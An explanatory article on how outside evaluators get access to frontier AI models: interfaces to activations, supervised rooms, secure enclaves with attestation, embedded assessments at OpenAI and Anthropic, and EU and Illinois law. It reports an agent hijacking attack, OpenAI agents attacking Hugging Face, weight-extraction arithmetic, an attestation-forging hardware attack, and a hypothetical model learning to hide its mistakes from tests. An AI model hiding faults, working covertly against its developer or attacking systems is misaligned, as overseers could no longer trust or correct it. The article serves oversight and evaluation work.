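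Developers already give some testers more access than the public gets. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June through an API that offered the final model, a "railfree" version (one without the usual guardrails) and the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up its agent software and answered a questionnaire about risks. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its public post. Readers have good reason to think METR saw how the model reasoned, but they can't tell what METR would have added if it hadn't needed approval.

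CAISI has had similar access. For its July comparison with GLM-5.2, it used versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models without their system-level safeguards. It has also tested a finished product, ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI got early access to the agent and later attacked the released version. It found two new security flaws and at first thought that nobody could exploit them. It then combined them with a hijacking attack on the agent, which worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems that the agent could reach and impersonated the user on other websites. Someone with only the model's weights would have missed this, because the attack depended partly on the software around the model.

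The tester had no access to activations in either example. A developer could offer them, along with steering, through an interface like AISI's plugin for open-weight models. Some experiments don't need such an interface. The one-example training that exposed Cedar's hidden ability needs only the scores from before and after training and a fine-tuning service that accepts the tester's data.

The main technical difficulty is that internal values can give away the weights. Suppose one number in a layer's output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. If a tester sees an output of 4 for the input (1, 0) and an output of 5 for the input (0, 1), the weights must be 4 and 5. The same arithmetic works for a whole matrix:

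$$Y = WX \quad\Rightarrow\quad W = YX^{-1}$$

Each column of $X$ is one input to the matrix $W$, and each column of $Y$ is the matching output. If $W$ takes lists of 7,168 numbers, as many of Kimi K3's matrices do, 7,168 sufficiently different inputs are enough to recover it. One prompt of a few thousand words could supply them, though rounding would make the answer approximate. The attack works only if the interface returns the values immediately before and after a single matrix. An interface that returns only the total after each full layer reveals much less, because many operations lie between one total and the next.

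Returning a probe's score instead of the activations also helps, but only partly. Each score is one weighted sum of the activation's entries, so a tester who ran 7,168 different probes on the same token could calculate the whole activation. To prevent this, the developer would need to limit the number of probes or inspect them, and inspecting them would show the developer what the tester is looking for.

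Charnock and colleagues recommend logs and temporary accounts for other kinds of special access, and they say evaluators should get only what their role requires. These measures would probably reduce these risks too.

None of these measures lets the tester confirm that the results are genuine. A tester can ask for an activation before and after adding a steering vector and check that the difference equals the vector. This detects a broken interface, but it wouldn't detect that the developer had run the experiment on a different model, because that model would pass the same check. A tester with a copy at least knows that every experiment ran on the same files.

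### A room at the developer's office

The developer can have the tester work on the company's computers instead of sending results out. The company controls what enters and leaves the room. Charnock and colleagues note that other industries routinely use review rooms, escorts and personnel screening.

A secure room suits work that is hard to specify in advance. A researcher who finds that a probe reacts to the lock-picking question can look at the next layer, try a different direction or compute a gradient without waiting for someone to approve each step. The developer doesn't have to build an interface that can withstand attacks from the internet, because the tester can use the same tools as the developer's own researchers.

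METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, tried such conditions at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher. OpenAI gave the researchers access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, accompanied them on site and lent them devices that never left the premises. They studied OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, but the same physical rules would work for a study of activations.

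The rules protect the developer's files well but its ideas less well, because visitors can remember what they see. They give the tester almost no protection, because the company can read any secret questions typed into its computer, even if it promises not to. A government tester with sensitive questions about weapons might prefer an enclave, even though it makes exploration much slower.

The terms of publication matter as much as the access controls. OpenAI received a 61-page report from the two organisations, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the organisations could not independently disclose that it had done so. Both said they expected more transparency in future. Without that transparency, people who read only a short summary can't tell how important the omissions are.

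### A secure enclave, step by step

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer, designed so that even the computer's owner can't read its contents. A developer could load the weights into it and a tester could load secret questions, without either seeing what the other loaded.

Suppose a tester has 1,000 unpublished questions about breaking locks and wants to know how many of them a closed model will answer. The test would run like this:

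1. The developer and the tester agree on a program that loads a model, asks the questions, marks the replies and outputs one total. Both read the code, and each computes its fingerprint, a short number that changes completely if anyone alters a single character.
2. The machine loads the program into protected memory, and the hardware computes the fingerprint again from what it actually loaded.
3. The developer and the tester each send a fresh random number. The chip signs a statement containing the fingerprint, that number and an encryption key that the enclave has just created.
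4. Each side checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the fingerprint with its own. If they match, the developer encrypts the weights with the enclave's key, and the tester does the same with the questions.
5. The enclave decrypts both and runs the test. Anyone who looks at the machine's memory from outside should see only scrambled data.
6. The program releases the total, signed so that others can check where it came from. The enclave then erases the weights, questions and replies.

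The third step is called attestation. In symbols, the signed statement is:

$$S = \text{Sign}_k\big(H(\text{program}),\, n,\, e\big)$$

$H$ is the fingerprint function, $n$ is the random number, $e$ is the enclave's public key and $k$ is a secret key the manufacturer built into the chip. Without $n$, a dishonest owner could replay a statement from last week, when the machine was running the right program. Without $e$, the owner could show a genuine statement and then supply their own encryption key.

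The protection depends on what the program does. If the code contains a line that copies the questions into a log file, the hardware will still attest to the program, and the questions will leak. Both sides therefore need to read the code in the first step, and a short program is much safer than a full serving system with hundreds of thousands of lines.

#### Limits on what comes out

A white-box test needs a larger program than the one above. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (ICML 2026) proposes a standard interface inside the enclave that would give evaluators analytical signals without the raw parameters. A controlled release process would limit how much information leaves the enclave. The paper also describes three setups that divide trust differently among the participants.

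If a release limit allows the program to output only a yes or no for each of 1,000 questions, the results carry at most 1,000 bits, however someone tries to hide data in them. Kimi K3's files contain about 12.5 trillion bits, so smuggling them out this way would take about 12.5 billion such tests.

An output limit protects the weights very well, but it protects smaller secrets, such as a design detail or an exam question, rather poorly. A thousand bits can hold about 58 tokens, which is enough for one of the tester's shorter questions, and the number of layers in a closed model fits into a single byte. The two sides therefore still need to check what the results contain.

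#### Speed, weaknesses and scale

Enclaves used to be too slow for large models because they ran only on ordinary processors, but recent GPUs support them too. In a 2024 study of confidential computing on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, Zhu, Yin and colleagues found that the protected mode slowed typical language-model requests by less than 7%, and hardly at all for their largest model with long texts. Most of the slowdown came from encrypting data on its way between the processor and the GPU. Little data has to make that trip once the weights are on the GPU, but saving activations would send far more, so a study of internals might slow down more than ordinary requests did.

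The hardware has known weaknesses. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device costing under $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted signing keys from Intel's and AMD's systems and could forge attestations, including for Nvidia GPUs attached to such a server. The attacker has to be able to open the machine, and chip makers generally exclude physical attacks from what they promise to prevent. But such an attack is a realistic threat in an evaluation, because whoever hosts the server can open it. The tester's questions are at risk if the developer hosts it, and the weights are at risk if the tester does. A data centre run by someone both trust would be safer.

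An enclave also can't prove that the developer supplied the same model the public service runs. Attestation can cover a fingerprint of the weights, but that would prove only that two tests used the same files. To check for a mismatch, testers could send the same ordinary questions to the enclave and the public API and compare the replies statistically, as Gao and colleagues did with hosts of open-weight models. Filters and hidden instructions on the public service would complicate the comparison.

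The main practical drawback is the time it takes the tester. Every time the tester changes an experiment, the developer has to read and approve a new program with a new fingerprint. A fixed benchmark needs only one approval, but an investigation that follows up unexpected results might need dozens. Charnock and colleagues also mention that all parties still have to be online at the same time, and that privacy tools must become more efficient for large computations before developers can rely on them at scale.

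Nobody appears to have published an outside evaluation of a frontier-size closed model in an enclave. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a working prototype that ran standard safety benchmarks on a Llama 3.1 model. This is useful evidence that the basic sequence works, but much weaker evidence about a model like Kimi K3, where the protection would have to cover at least eight GPUs and the links between them. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes the underlying hardware as ready for production, but its proposed interface for studying a model's internals has yet to be built and tested. A small pilot on a large open-weight model would be a sensible next step, because a failure couldn't leak anything that isn't already public.

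### Evaluators inside the company

The arrangements described so far give outsiders access to a model. Embedded evaluators also study the company that runs it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines an embedded assessment as one in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, typically while working in its offices.

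Many important questions can't be answered from a model's weights. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it mattered what the agents could reach, which monitor was watching them and who read its warnings. Someone with a copy of the model would not learn any of this from it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests of the final version could not have caught the incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

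Training records can help outsiders find problems that tests of the finished model miss. In a post, Apollo Research proposes "training-run assessments", in which outsiders examine intermediate versions of a model, its attempts at training tasks, the rewards it received and how the developer responded to warning signs. Suppose a model learns halfway through training to hide mistakes, and later learns to hide them so well that tests no longer catch it. An evaluator with the earlier versions could still see the behaviour, while one with only the finished model may find nothing. Apollo has an interest in the proposal because it hopes to do this work itself, but the reasoning holds whoever does it.

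The first trials were small. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several unknown vulnerabilities. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood investigated at OpenAI for six days. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Even with more access, the investigators would have needed more people or time to rely less on the agents.

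In their September paper, Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. They want developers to give evaluators whatever they request or explain the specific reason for refusing. Developers could redact sensitive details but not merely embarrassing findings, and evaluators would say whether the redactions mattered to the conclusions. Serious unresolved problems would go to the company's board and, if that failed, to a government body.

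They also acknowledge that evaluators inside a company may come across secrets unrelated to their work. Supervision, separate workspaces, background checks and a waiting period before joining a competitor would reduce the risk. But employees may speak less freely to an evaluator who has a company escort.

### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used an essay to commit the company to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised outsiders employee-like access. Six days after the essay, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access "comparable to an employee's". Evaluators will observe models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and talk directly to staff. Faculty,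 Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards.

This is a broad description, but Anthropic said many details were still open and no standards yet existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. The announcement is therefore evidence of what Anthropic intended in September, but it doesn't show what an evaluator can open on a company computer.

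Money is the most obvious concern. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic justified this by citing the urgency of the work and said pooled or government funding should eventually replace direct payment. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers published a letter asking that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess and receive no payment that depends on their findings. Direct payment doesn't necessarily break the second condition, but an evaluator that wants its contract renewed may still hesitate to publish unfavorable findings.

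Anthropic was also talking to METR, which would use its own funds. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Any one of these ties would matter less if there were several evaluators with different funders.

### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

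*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 22 September OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before publication. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI models.

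ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the general terms. Depending on their task, assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and conversations with the staff responsible. The newsletter thezvi reproduces the terms for each assessor:

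| Assessor | What it will examine | Access that OpenAI describes |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Checkpoints, the model's attempts at training and test tasks, and monitoring records for that run |
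| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, supporting safety documents, researchers |
| Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

The staffing, time and scope also vary. Apollo is sending six people for four months. Transluce has six weeks, and both sides intend a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027 with deeper access. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. OpenAI has agreed in principle to a second METR assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring, but the two still have to settle its scope.

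Goodfire's project is the one that focuses on activations and other internals. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi compares the project to contract work. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but the project may produce the least public evidence about the models' safety, even though it looks most closely inside the models.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, lists access to code, data sets, reinforcement-learning results with the available reasoning and rewards, and intermediate checkpoints that can be queried. This would allow a good part of the training-run assessment that Apollo had proposed. But the access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, or for reasons of security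 or intellectual property.

### Is this employee-level access?

By most accounts, outside assessors cannot get information as freely as employees can. Apollo may speak only to staff whom OpenAI has authorised, although it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's researchers, the researchers have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). An employee studying the same problem would probably start by searching those messages and asking colleagues.

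The four projects are also narrow in scope. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment is less extensive than METR had proposed. In October, METR had said that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. According to thezvi, none of the projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was one of the main reasons for having evaluators inside. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and wondering why they had to after Altman's public promise.

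OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments. A spokesperson told NPR that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and can seek an official statement about something they learned informally. In its announcement, OpenAI says the rules balance deep access with security, confidentiality, oversight and independence. It also presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026 in which AI companies accepted independent assessments of their controls.

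The security argument has some merit. Company messages contain product plans and personal matters as well as safety discussions, and an evaluator who later joined a competitor could take much of that knowledge with them. But this is a better reason to limit copying messages than to ban reading them, especially if evaluators read them on company devices in a supervised room. The lack of standards explains why OpenAI might start with a pilot, but not why the pilot should offer so much less than Altman had promised.

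The two sides differ most on who has to give reasons. In the September proposal by Charnock and colleagues, evaluators see what an employee would see, and the developer must justify each exception. In OpenAI's agreements, evaluators see what the agreed scope includes and must negotiate for anything else. The second approach is weakest against problems nobody expected, because nobody would have thought to include them in the scope.

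Apollo Research did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the agreement. Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, however, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions. OpenAI also may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. These terms are clearly better than those of the summer pilot, which didn't allow the evaluators to disclose redactions.

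EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect them doing so. Apollo's complaint about access may concern the limits agreed in November rather than new ones. Either way, a later report that Apollo found no subversion should carry much less weight if it also lists large areas that Apollo couldn't examine.

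### What the law requires

These agreements are voluntary, but European law gives regulators a right to demand access. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance when the documents it has requested are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel that advises it. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this. It may request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools", including source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

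The article's wording seems broad enough to cover an interface to a model's internals, though it doesn't mention activations, weights or enclaves. It leaves the detailed arrangements to implementing acts that the Commission must adopt. It gives no access to a university group or nonprofit that the Commission hasn't appointed.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act, is more detailed. Appendix 3.4 of its safety chapter calls for evaluation teams, inside or outside the company, to have suitable access to the model, along with information, time and computing power. That access can include activations, gradients, logits and versions with few safeguards. The qualification "as appropriate" leaves the developer considerable room to decide how much of this a particular test needs.

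Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their models as well. There are exceptions for a model that is at least as safe as one already assessed, and for a developer that looks for qualified evaluators in good time and can't find any. A developer can therefore meet the requirement for outside testing by giving evaluators API access, if it can defend that level of access as appropriate.

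In the United States, Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's safety provisions. Charnock and colleagues note that these developers must also publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A compliance audit may consist largely of reading documents and interviewing staff, so auditors could easily complete one without examining the model's internals.

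### Two scales for outside access

Two proposals from January 2026 try to replace vague words such as "appropriate" with defined levels. In their January paper, Charnock and colleagues divide access into what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it and how long they have. They then combine these into three levels and match each to one of the standards that the Code accepts as appropriate:

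| Level | Model access | Information | The Code's wording | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | "Best practice" | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | "The state of the art" | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | "More innovative" processes | A major change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

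The scale is useful because it separates the kind of access from its duration, a distinction that a single label tends to hide. An evaluator who has gradients for three days may learn less than one who has plain prompts for two months. Apollo and the UK's AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas Charnock and colleagues' longest category is more than 20 business days.

Matching the levels to the Code is the authors' own interpretation. Under it, a developer could offer only AL1 for a very capable new model and still call it best practice, because the Code treats any of the three standards as potentially appropriate. To prevent this, regulators would have to insist that the level rise with the risk, as the last column of the table suggests.

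Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which measure how much an auditor still has to take on trust. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly assess one system. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at AAL-1 and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon, where auditors would see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more widely at how it manages risk. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

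A test can score high on one scale and low on the other. A tester who steers a model through a developer's API has white-box access on the first scale, but would score low on the second if nothing confirmed which model was answering. A simple benchmark run in an enclave scores low on the first scale and high on the second.

Brundage and colleagues also think that audit findings should expire when their assumptions stop being true, for example when the developer changes the model or the software around it. They want auditors to disclose financial relationships, and they recommend looking for ways to pay auditors that depend less on the companies being audited. Several of the paper's many co-authors work for Apollo, METR or Transluce, which stand to gain from a larger market for audits, though these proposals would also constrain those organizations.

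OpenAI's November agreements partly fit the description of AAL-2. The assessors see much more non-public material than they could through an API, and Apollo can check some statements against training records. But each project covers only a few claims or a single training run, and OpenAI selects the employees who explain the evidence. So even the four reports together would fall short of the company-wide audit that Brundage and colleagues have in mind.
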